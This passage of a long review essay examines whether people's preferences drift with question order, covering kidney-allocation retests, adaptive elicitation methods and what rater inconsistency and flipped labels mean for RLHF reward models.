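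If only the change in her view of flat A lasts, her answer on Monday could influence her answer to another question about A the following week. It would not make her more likely to prefer flat D, which she has never seen, just because D is also close to work. An experiment that repeats the same flats after a week could then show a lasting effect of order, while one that introduces new flats would show none.

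Memory is an obvious reason the effect on an option might last longer. Sharot and colleagues think people don't need to remember the choice, since other studies have found changes in people who didn't. But they accept that people might remember the rating they gave shortly after choosing and repeat it years later. That alone wouldn't explain the difference between the experiments, because Simon and colleagues also asked for ratings just after the choice.

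The jobs were also no longer available, which gave students little reason to keep thinking about them. Simon and colleagues suggest that shifts may last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as when someone regrets her choice of car every time she fills it with petrol. They also expect more lasting change when the features are new to people, as a pram's are to a first-time parent. This fits Hoeffler and Ariely's argument that people construct preferences when they are new to a type of product. It is harder to see why novelty would make shifts in holiday ratings last longer than shifts in job ratings, since students have probably thought about holidays before.

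The difference between features and options seems the most plausible explanation, but it is a guess. Neither team measured both in the same people. In a direct test, people would choose between jobs, then rate both the jobs and their features a week later.

### The same kidney patients for two weeks

Retesting choices is more relevant to pairwise questions than retesting ratings, because ratings may fade or last without affecting what people choose. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which was 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second. People who drop out may be less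 careful than those who stay, so the results could make the original groups look more consistent than they were.

In the second study, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly people depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they could work after the transplant, and their weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features varied to make repeats harder to recognise. Two other questions checked attention by including a patient who would lose years of life from the transplant. The remaining 46 questions used patients with randomly chosen features.

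Three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with over 99% of answers favouring the same patient. The other three were controversial, with less than 75% favouring either patient. In one of these, patient A would gain ten years of life, had waited five years, had one elderly dependant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependants and was obese. Patient A was favoured in 52.9% of answers.

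Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, since one patient must receive at least half of the answers. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. In the first study, stability on the pairs intended to be controversial was higher, at 89.7% to 95.3%, but people agreed with one another too much on two of those pairs for them to count as controversial.

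On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when their preferences put the two patients further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The researchers calculated this gap by using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much each person cared about each feature. Both preference discovery and preference construction predict that close calls will be less stable.

Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the pair described above. In the second study, they had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. They rarely noticed that they had pressed the wrong button, although they could still have misjudged a patient.

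### Whether people changed how they decide

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then used it to predict the person's answer for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million in the second study. If the predictions from one person's models often differed between sessions, the person might have changed how they were deciding. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule. The table shows how often the predictions matched when the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

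| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One person, separate sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated fixed rule, separate sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The researchers took the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed their decision model between sessions. But the simulated rule never made errors. A person with an equally fixed rule could fall short of 88.6% because she made different errors in each session, which would produce different models.

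Even the simulated rule scored below 100%, because 60 answers are not enough to recover it exactly. As a rough calculation, if each fitted model differed from the true rule on 6% of pairs, and these errors were unrelated between sessions, two models would agree on about 88.7% of pairs (0.94² + 0.06²). If a real person's mistakes raised the error rate to 11.5%, agreement would fall to 79.6%, even though her rule had not changed.

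A researcher could check this with data from the second study. Each repeated pair appeared twice in a session, so the researcher could estimate how often people contradicted themselves within a session, then add errors at that rate to the simulated rule. If agreement stayed well above 79.6%, the case for changing preferences would be much stronger.

The simulated rule was probably also easier to learn than a real person's. It gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then used the other features one at a time to break ties. Waiting time had four possible values, so it alone would settle about three quarters of random pairs. Someone who weighs five features against each other has a more complicated rule, and 60 answers may reveal less of it.

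Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of the same person agreed only about six points more often than models of different people. However, each model in the comparison between people used all of a person's sessions, while each model in the comparison within a person used only one. The extra answers make the models of different people more precise, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The researchers accept that someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick either without changing how they decide.

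Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Agreement between models of the same person from different sessions fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Like the similar decline Spicer and colleagues found for gambles, this is a small sign of drift, although practice could explain part of it.

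Some of the more consistent people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people could have been forming a clearer preference or just getting tired. Among the 153 least consistent people, the estimated importance of the features seemed to change a great deal, but the researchers measured this by adding up the changes from each session to the next. That total can never fall, and random errors would increase it even if someone's priorities stayed the same.

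### Judging AI responses again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small retest of people's judgments of AI responses. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them, such as their interests and recent activities, and the other did not. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

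Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% for the 46 pairs in which they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% for the 29 in which they had called it slightly better. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six if all 75 judgments were independent, and the evidence is weaker than that because they came from only ten people. The gap is in the same direction as in the kidney results, where choices between closely matched options were less stable.

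The 68% for judgments of AI responses and the 87% for judgments about kidneys are not directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that the AI judgments are much less stable. The 68% is the share of pairs on which two answers matched. For the 87%, Boerstler and colleagues compared up to 20 answers with the one each person gave most often. Someone who independently picks the same patient 87% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only about 77% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77.

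Guessing also affects the two measures differently. Two random choices between A and B match half the time. Over ten random choices, one option will usually get more than half by luck, so the average stability score is about 62%. With only two answers, the score is 100% if they match and 50% if they don't, so 68.0% agreement becomes an average stability score of 84.0%, much closer to the result for the controversial kidney pairs.

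Even this conversion is imperfect, because people judging the AI responses could also answer "about the same." They had originally preferred one response in all 75 retested pairs, so a tie three days later counted as disagreement. The other 32% therefore includes people who no longer had a preference as well as those who reversed it. In the full study, 18% of the judgments were ties. Someone who answered at random but chose ties that often would pick the original response again only about 41% of the time.

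### Why the retests do not test order-induced drift

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people's answers changed, as did *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Neither compared groups randomly assigned to different question orders, so their results don't show whether an earlier question caused the changes.

High stability wouldn't rule out an order effect either. If the first few kidney questions led someone to believe that waiting time matters most, and she still believed it two weeks later, her stability score would be close to 100%.

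The kidney data could still support a limited test of temporary effects. Most pairs had random features, so a repeated pair would sometimes follow a question in which waiting time favoured the chosen patient, and sometimes one in which it favoured the other patient. As in the three-question experiment, a researcher should group the answers by what participants were shown, not by what they chose.

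A similar test would be harder with the AI responses, because people judged answers to their own questions and so saw different pairs. A researcher could assign each person to one of two orders and compare how often each group preferred the response that used personal information, but this would take far more than ten people.

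## Fixed, random and adaptive question orders in systems that learn preferences

A system that learns preferences can ask everyone its questions in the same order, shuffle them separately for each person, or use adaptive questioning, which bases each question on the person's answers so far. If order affects people's answers, each method leads to a different kind of error.

### When an order effect averages out

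Suppose everyone in a large group values flat A 1 unit above flat C on the Bradley–Terry scale, so that 73% would pick A if order had no effect. Suppose also that half of the possible question orders raise A's lead to 2 by the time people compare the two flats, and the other half lower it to 0. The last column shows the lead an analyst would infer from the answers.

| Order of the questions | A's lead at the comparison | Share picking A | Inferred lead |
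|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Everyone gets an order that favours A | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Everyone gets an order that favours C | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Each person gets a random order | 2 for half, 0 for half | 69% | 0.8 |

If everyone sees the same order, the share picking A is wrong by 15 or 23 percentage points, depending on the order. Randomising the order cuts the error to four points. Some error remains because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as a lead grows, so raising A's lead by 1 changes its share less than lowering it by 1. With an order effect of 0.2 instead of 1, the remaining error is only 0.2 percentage points. If the flats are equally good, no error remains.

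The errors cancel only if orders that favour A are as common as orders that favour C. Shuffling changes the order of the questions but not their subjects. If most of the questions bring up the journey to work, perhaps 70% of the shuffled orders will favour A, and 77% of people will pick A.

The individual profiles are wrong even when the average is nearly right. In the last row of the table, half of the people have a lead of 2 and half have no preference, although they all started with a lead of 1. A website that recommended flats to each person from her own answers would use the wrong values for everyone. Recruiting more people would make the average more precise but would not correct the individual profiles. If the effect fades after a few questions, the system can ask each person about A and C at several random points and average her answers. If the effect lasts, this won't help, because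 each person has only one first question.

A fixed order can help researchers compare groups. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether commuters like flat A more than pensioners do. If the order shifts both groups' values by the same amount, the estimate for each group will be wrong, but the difference between the groups will be right. Random orders would add variation between people and make a small difference harder to detect. But a fixed order provides no evidence of how people would have answered in a different order.

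### How adaptive questioning works

Adaptive questioning aims to learn more from each answer. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. After each answer, the system fits a model of the person's values to all her answers so far and uses it to choose the next question. In the researchers' version, the software draws 1,000 random pairs before every question and asks about the one whose answer should reveal the most.

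Uncertainty sampling picks the pair for which the model's predicted chance of either choice is closest to 50%. If the model predicts a 95% chance that a woman will pick A over B, the system will probably learn little by asking her. It should learn more by asking her to choose between A and C if the model predicts a 52% chance that she will pick A.

However, a prediction of 50% can mean either that she is indifferent or that the system doesn't yet know which flat she likes. A method called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues described in 2011, separates these cases. It considers many possible sets of values for her and gives more weight to those that fit her answers so far. Each set implies a probability p that she picks the first option. The score for a pair is then

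information = H(average p) − average H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p is 50%, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose half of the plausible sets of values give her a 90% chance of picking A over C, and the other half give her a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the first term is 1. Each set on its own leaves an uncertainty of 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. For flats D and E, every plausible set gives 50%, so the score is 1 − 1, or zero. Uncertainty sampling would rate the two questions equally, while BALD would select the question about A and C.

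Both methods favour pairs whose answers the model can't yet predict, and many of these pairs will be closely matched. If people build preferences while answering, order should matter most when the options are closely matched. Adaptive questioning may therefore concentrate on the questions whose answers are easiest to influence.

People can benefit from adaptive questions. In the survey on COVID-19 patients described in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, 193 people answered both adaptive and random questions, then compared the policies that the system recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 preferred the policy based on the adaptive questions and 61 preferred the one based on the random questions.

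Of the 193 people, 128 received a set of adaptive questions that nobody else received. Each person's questions depended on their own answers, so people who received different questions probably had different preferences to begin with. A researcher therefore can't attribute a difference between them to the questions, though she could have if she had assigned the questions at random.

### Keeping the winner

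An older form of adaptive questioning is useful for finding one good option quickly. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a method by Brochu and colleagues in which the winner of each comparison is compared with a new option in the next. To choose the new option, the software balances trying options it predicts the person will like with trying options whose appeal is still uncertain.

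If being the favourite gives an option an advantage, as in the wine-tasting experiment, this method gives one option that advantage in every question. Suppose each win raises a flat's value by 0.2. After five wins, a flat's value will be 1 higher than that of an equally good newcomer, and it will win the sixth comparison 73% of the time. In a shuffled survey, its next opponent would often have won some comparisons too, so the difference would be smaller.

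Zintgraf and colleagues also tried asking people to place each new option in a ranked list. This produced better estimates of what people wanted, and people liked it more than pairwise questions. They could rearrange the list as they went, and so could demote an early favourite. One drawback is that the list keeps growing.

### What a newer method still assumes

Researchers have made their models of people's errors more realistic while keeping the preferences fixed. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent a person's ideal option as a point, w, and assume that she tends to choose whichever option is closer to it. If the options are at distances d₁ and d₂ from w, then

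P(option 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = (d₂² − d₁²) / (σ₀ √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴))

and σ₀ determines how often she makes errors. Suppose a woman's ideal bedroom temperature is 21°C and σ₀ is 0.5. She picks 21°C over 19°C 88% of the time. She picks 20.1°C over 19.9°C only 63% of the time, because they are so similar. She also picks 30°C over 10°C only 63% of the time, because both are so far from what she wants. The software therefore looks for pairs that are neither too similar nor too different.

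These probabilities depend only on w, σ₀ and the two options. They are the same whether a pair comes first or fortieth, and whatever she has just answered. The software revises its estimate of w after every answer but treats w itself as fixed.

### How one chance answer can separate two people

Suppose Nora and Ruth would each pay exactly £100 a month more for a flat 20 minutes closer to work. A simple adaptive system starts with a range of £0 to £200 for this amount. In each question, it asks them to choose between a close flat and a cheaper, more distant one, with the rent difference set at the middle of the remaining range. After each answer, it discards half of that woman's range.

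The first rent difference is £100, so both women are indifferent. Nora happens to pick the close flat and Ruth the cheap one. The system then asks Nora about £150 and Ruth about £50.

If Nora's and Ruth's values stay fixed and they make no errors, the next questions bring their estimates back together. Nora picks the cheap flat at £150, £125, £112.50 and £106.25, so the system estimates that she would pay about £103. It estimates about £97 for Ruth. The estimates differ by only £6, although the women have answered different questions, and further questions would shrink the gap.

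Now suppose each question moves a woman's value a quarter of the way towards the rent difference it mentions, and she then answers according to her new value.

| Question | Rent difference | Nora's value | Nora's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100.00 | £100.00 | Close flat, by chance |
| 2 | £150.00 | £112.50 | Cheap flat |
| 3 | £125.00 | £115.63 | Cheap flat |
| 4 | £112.50 | £114.84 | Close flat |
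| 5 | £118.75 | £115.82 | Cheap flat |

The system estimates that Nora would pay about £116. Ruth's answers mirror Nora's, and her estimate is about £84. The two women wanted the same thing, but one chance answer put their estimates £31 apart.

Both estimates are accurate, because Nora would now pay about £116. A designer who tested the system against her latest preferences would find an error of less than £1, even though Nora would have paid only £100 before the interview. If both women had answered the same five questions, their values would have changed in the same way, whatever they picked first. The lasting gap therefore requires both adaptive questioning and preferences that change in response to the questions.

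The figure of a quarter is invented. Bateman and colleagues found that the influence of a starting price faded with repetition, so the gap is likely to be smaller in practice.

### Errors that look like changing preferences

Adaptive questions can also make fixed preferences appear to change. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) examines a widely used marketing survey in which people rate how strongly they prefer one product to another. The software picks pairs that it estimates to be almost equally attractive. Some of these estimates are wrong, and the software is more likely to pick a pair if it has underestimated the gap between the two products. People's answers therefore tend to show larger gaps than the software predicted, and the software raises its estimates.

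Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with identical, unchanging values and random errors in their answers. The average estimate was 11.8 for a feature worth 10 points and 111.6 for one worth 100. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. An analyst could easily mistake this growth for people coming to care more about the features as the survey went on, an error Hauser and Toubia warn against. The bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but replaced the errors in the answers with new ones, which had not influenced the choice of questions.

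The researchers also looked at real answers about laptop bags from 88 people randomly assigned to a fixed set of questions and 80 assigned to adaptive ones. The estimated values of the features were 42% higher on average with the adaptive questions, and a handle's value was estimated at $28 instead of $16. Estimation bias and a real effect of the questions on what people wanted may each have contributed to the difference. The groups were also small enough for chance to matter.

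The bias comes from combining ratings with a search for evenly matched pairs. When people only chose between products, Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias in the adaptive method they tested. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* adds that analysts can ignore how the software selected the questions if they base their estimates on the likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers given a person's values. The software selects each question using only the answers already recorded, so its selection adds no further information about the person's values. But the analyst still needs the right formula for that probability, and this argument doesn't justify the estimate if the formula assumes fixed values and the questions have changed them.

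### Simulations in which preferences change

Keswani and colleagues tested what happens when preferences change during adaptive questioning, partly because answers had varied in the kidney-allocation study. They simulated people who score each option by a weighted sum of its features. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions. The researchers changed the person's weights once, at a set point such as after 10, 20 or 30 questions. They then measured how well the system predicted that person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

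The researchers compared BALD and a form of uncertainty sampling with random questions. In one version, the person simplified her decision by keeping only her most important feature. In another, she kept one feature at random. In a third, she went from using one feature to using them all. The most drastic change replaced all her weights with new random ones.

Both adaptive methods were more accurate than random questions before people's preferences changed. With five features, BALD usually recovered well afterwards. When people switched after 10 questions to considering only their most important feature, BALD became more accurate than random questions again within another 10 questions. After a complete change of weights, this took up to 20 questions.

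With ten features, recovery was much harder. When people kept only their most important feature after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The same was true after a complete change of weights. In the adaptive methods, the old answers distorted both the estimate and the choice of what to ask next, while with random questions they distorted only the estimate. Smaller changes did much less damage. For example, the adaptive methods recovered well when people went from ten features to their four most important.

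The advantage of adaptive questions also depended on the kind of noise. BALD still beat random questions when errors entered only after people had worked out the value of each option, even when the errors were large. But the adaptive methods had almost no advantage when people's weights varied randomly from one question to the next. That is closer to the case of someone who weighs things differently every time she answers, although the simulated weights varied around a fixed average.

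The researchers imposed each change, so a simulated person's weights switched after 20 questions whatever the system had asked her. The simulations therefore show how well adaptive questioning copes with drift, but not whether it causes drift. Testing that would require letting each question or answer change the weights, running the same simulated people through different orders, and comparing the results with both their original and their final preferences. In the example of Nora and Ruth, only the comparison with their original preferences reveals a problem.

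Some newer simulations let questions affect what people know about their own preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) simulates shoppers who begin with preferences about only a few features. A shopper can form a preference about price when a shopping assistant asks about it, but she may need to see examples to form one about a pattern, or hear an explanation to form one about a fabric. In a supporting study, 25 people considered the features of a sweater. Those who first asked for examples could then state a preference 85% of the time, and those who first asked for an explanation could 75% of the time.

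The assistant's questions determine which features a simulated shopper forms preferences about, but not what she prefers. The researchers give each shopper a target product in advance, and any preference she forms matches that product. She also never forgets or revises a preference. Two conversations that cover the same features in different orders leave her with the same preferences, unless one ends early. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes simulated shoppers and travellers who have all their preferences from the start, but reveal some only if the assistant mentions the right feature.

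*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) also reports a test with real people. Some participants had a language model help them work out what they wanted, while others wrote it down themselves. The researchers compared the two groups' judgments of test examples and found no sign that the language model had shifted them. This is somewhat reassuring, but a group comparison can miss shifts when adaptive questions push people in opposite directions, as with Nora and Ruth, who ended up £31 apart but still averaged £100.

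### Remedies and their costs

A system can set aside some random questions and use them only to check its predictions. With ten such questions per person, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for one person, but less than two points across 200 people. Setting these questions aside also leaves the system with ten fewer informative answers from each person. The check shows only whether the system can predict what people want now, so it would not have revealed any problem with the estimate for Nora.

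Repeating a few early questions at the end is an unreliable way to detect drift in one person's preferences. With an error rate of 0.20, 32% of repeated answers would change through noise alone, so two changes out of five are almost no evidence of drift. Matching answers can also hide drift. If the system asked Nora about £100 again, she would pick the close flat again, but this time because she had come to prefer it.

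The designer can learn more by randomly assigning each person one of several orders for the first few questions, then letting the adaptive method choose the rest. If the groups end up with different preferences on average, the starting order must have caused the difference, even though later questions depended on people's answers. However, each person answers fewer informative questions, and the study needs hundreds of people per group to detect even a ten-percentage-point difference in how often they choose an option.

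In another method, Even Swaps, the path through a series of questions can affect people's decisions. A person using it makes options easier to compare by trading one feature for another. Someone choosing a flat, for example, might say how much lower the rent would have to be to make up for a journey 20 minutes longer. Once every flat has the same journey time, she can ignore it and move on to the next feature. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that different paths systematically led people to different choices, because small biases in successive swaps added up. People gave too much weight to losses and to the feature in which they stated their answer, such as rent.

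Five swaps that each favour the same flat by £10 create a total bias of £50, but if three favour one flat and two favour the other, the net bias is £10. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, therefore looked for paths on which the biases cancel out. They suggest changing the reference option, adding an imaginary option to serve as the reference, stating every trade in terms of an extra feature that is the same for all options, and restarting partway through with fewer options.

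The slides for *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis* report tests of combinations of these techniques on simulated people with built-in biases. The ordinary method reached the same decision as an unbiased process 86% of the time. Three combinations raised this to between 92% and 94%, and a fourth reached 98% but needed about twice as many swaps. These figures depend on the biases assumed in the simulation, and the techniques correct for biased answers rather than for preferences that have changed.

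If preferences change, the system can discount old answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers, or weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its age, but they tested neither idea. With the second method, the latest answer counts fully, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a third. For a simple average, 50 answers weighted this way are only about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones, so the random error roughly doubles. If the person's preferences were stable all along, the weighting adds this error without any benefit.

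Discounting also favours whatever the person wants at the end. This makes sense if she has learned something or her circumstances have changed. If the questions have changed her preferences, discounting helps the system follow that change. For Nora, it would give the most weight to the answers she gave after her value had risen to about £116, and the least to the one she gave when it was still £100.

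## What order effects would mean for AI trained on human feedback

The system that questioned Nora learned only about her, but in RLHF a limited number of raters train a model that many other people will use. An order effect could therefore influence replies to people who never saw the questions. The risk is greatest if raters don't have firm preferences about AI outputs, and researchers have studied whether they do more closely than they have studied order effects.

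### How consistently people rate AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score replies from AI models on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful requests to an AI are, from 0 to 100. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the prompts were very similar but the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the pairs they examined, 136 of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

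Many of the PRISM pairs don't show that anyone changed their mind. In 70 of the 136, the prompts matched but the replies differed, so one reply may have deserved a higher score. When Ghafouri and colleagues required the same prompt, reply and AI model, 44 pairs remained, with scores 35 points apart on average. They examined only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points, so these 44 don't show how often people score an identical reply differently.

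They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion. For example, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real preference that hadn't settled.

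This classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But someone might score a greeting by comparing it with the replies she has just read, and then the order would affect her score. The analysis didn't consider what people had rated in between.

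In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared requests that seemed to mean the same thing. Two requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and one person rated them 100 and 0. About 24% of people rated the two more than 30 points apart, and the average ratings were 80 and 65, so the wording probably mattered. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Noise could explain that result just as well as wording, and only exact repeats would show which did.

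Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the most inconsistent people changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency here without using repeated answers. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

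Someone who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all at 80. The more consistent half of the group gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the effect of filtering, but leaving out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average already includes the more consistent half.

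They repeatedly drew panels of five people. Drawing only from the more consistent half of people, instead of from everyone, changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. They don't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would change with a random half. Some would, because almost any new panel can reach a different verdict on a request that divides people evenly.

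None of these analyses tests sequence order. Ghafouri and colleagues use "order consistency" to refer to position order. They recommend varying the sequence of items only in the most expensive of their three proposed sets of checks.

### Swapped choices between AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people for choice blindness during a typical RLHF task. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For ten of these choices, they then saw a single reply, supposedly the one they had picked, and explained why it was better. In four of the ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected. People missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 people missed all four.

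People who don't object to a swap may still remember their choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanations matched the reply they had originally picked, even though the other one was on the screen. The explanations matched the displayed reply in 42 cases and were too vague to match either in 71.

The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap didn't make any recorded answer wrong. Wu didn't ask people to compare the same pair again, so the experiment can't show whether the swap changed their preferences, as swaps did in the original work with faces.

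The result might be evidence against some order effects. A rater who can't recognise the reply she chose a few seconds ago is less likely to choose the next one to be consistent with it. But a topic still on her mind could influence her anyway.

Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is probably because many of the pairs were close calls or people were applying different standards. If raters construct their preferences, order should matter most under these conditions.

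### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic, after randomly reversing some of the labels that record which reply was preferred. The table shows the results for the smaller of two models, tested on comparisons that were not in its training data.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model changed its choice |
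|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 percentage points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 percentage points | 44% |

The average gap between the scores of winning and losing replies shrank much faster than accuracy did. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Wu warns that developers who monitor only accuracy could miss the damage.

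The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of this pattern. If a share p of raters prefers reply A to reply B, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If p is 80% and s is 16%, then p′ is about 70%. The gap in value between A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.87, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Random errors weaken the preferences the reward model learns without reversing them, so with enough data it can still rank the replies correctly. If half of the labels are wrong, they contain no information. Wu found that a model trained on such labels was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 replies, although the scores it gave its picks kept rising with the number of replies.

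An order effect is unlikely to resemble random errors, because it can push many raters in the same direction, particularly when the choice is close. In a more relevant test, Wu reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score. This nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But reversing every label is a much larger change than an order effect that raises the share choosing one reply from 50% to 60%.

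### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same comparisons of AI outputs in randomly assigned orders and then checked whether their preferences differed. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of labelling.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective various texts were. One reported that reading several highly subjective texts made them more sensitive to objectivity, so they gave the next texts lower scores than they might have otherwise. This is a plausible contrast effect, but the evidence is one person's impression, and each annotator saw the texts in a different random order. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites earlier work in which annotators labeled tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The order of the two tasks changed how often annotators applied each label.

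*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that people labelled the emotions in speech differently, and agreed with each other less, when they got the utterances in context instead of in random order. However, context provides information about what the speaker means, so labels could differ even if nobody's standards had changed.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how a small project can check for drift. Two annotators marked whether they found certain sentences in research papers annoying. The items came in random order and included 80 hidden repeats. One annotator labeled 61 of the repeats the same way both times, and the other labeled 67 the same way. The second annotator found 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which she labeled on a different day, but the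 rate was steady within each batch. Something may have changed between the two days, but the steady rates give no sign that answering the questions changed her standards.

A direct test need not be expensive. A researcher could adapt the three-question experiment with flats, using a warm reply as A, a brief one as B and an off-topic one as W, and randomise whether A–W or B–W comes just before A–B. If 100 raters each did this for 20 prompts, they would give about 1,000 A–B answers in each order, enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points if the answers are independent. Testing for lasting effects would still require giving different people different orders.

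Developers could also repeat some items during ordinary feedback collection. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Saving the order in which each rater saw the pairs would cost almost nothing.

### Whether better noise models and more raters are enough

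A defender of current practice could argue that enough raters and a better model of their errors would solve the problem. Suppose raters value a warm reply and a brief one equally, but 60% choose the warm one after a question about a grieving user and 40% do after a question about a computer bug. Randomizing the order would cancel these effects out, as it did with the equally good flats.

A richer model can also measure the order effect:

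P(warm reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u_warm − u_brief + cz]))

Here z is 1 after the question about grief and −1 after the question about the bug. The shares of 60% and 40% imply that c is 0.4 and that the two replies have equal value. The defender is therefore right about this case, as long as the developer randomised and recorded the order.

Suppose every rater gets the question about grief first. A real preference of 0.4 for warmth with no order effect would produce the same 60% as equal values with an order effect of 0.4. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right, whatever model of the errors we use and however many raters there are.

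Giving each rater a separate error rate wouldn't help either, because an order effect can change people's answers without making anyone careless. It could even make the problem worse if the developer gives more weight to consistent raters, one of the options Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. A rater who adopts a rule after her first question and applies it all day will look very consistent, and may count for more than a rater who was less influenced by that question but changes her mind more often. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of weighting improves reward models.

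They also argue that ordinary noise models can't easily account for the tendency of less consistent people to give lower harm ratings. A model with a separate leniency setting for each person could, but it wouldn't show whether the lenient or the strict raters were right, which is a question about values as well as statistics.

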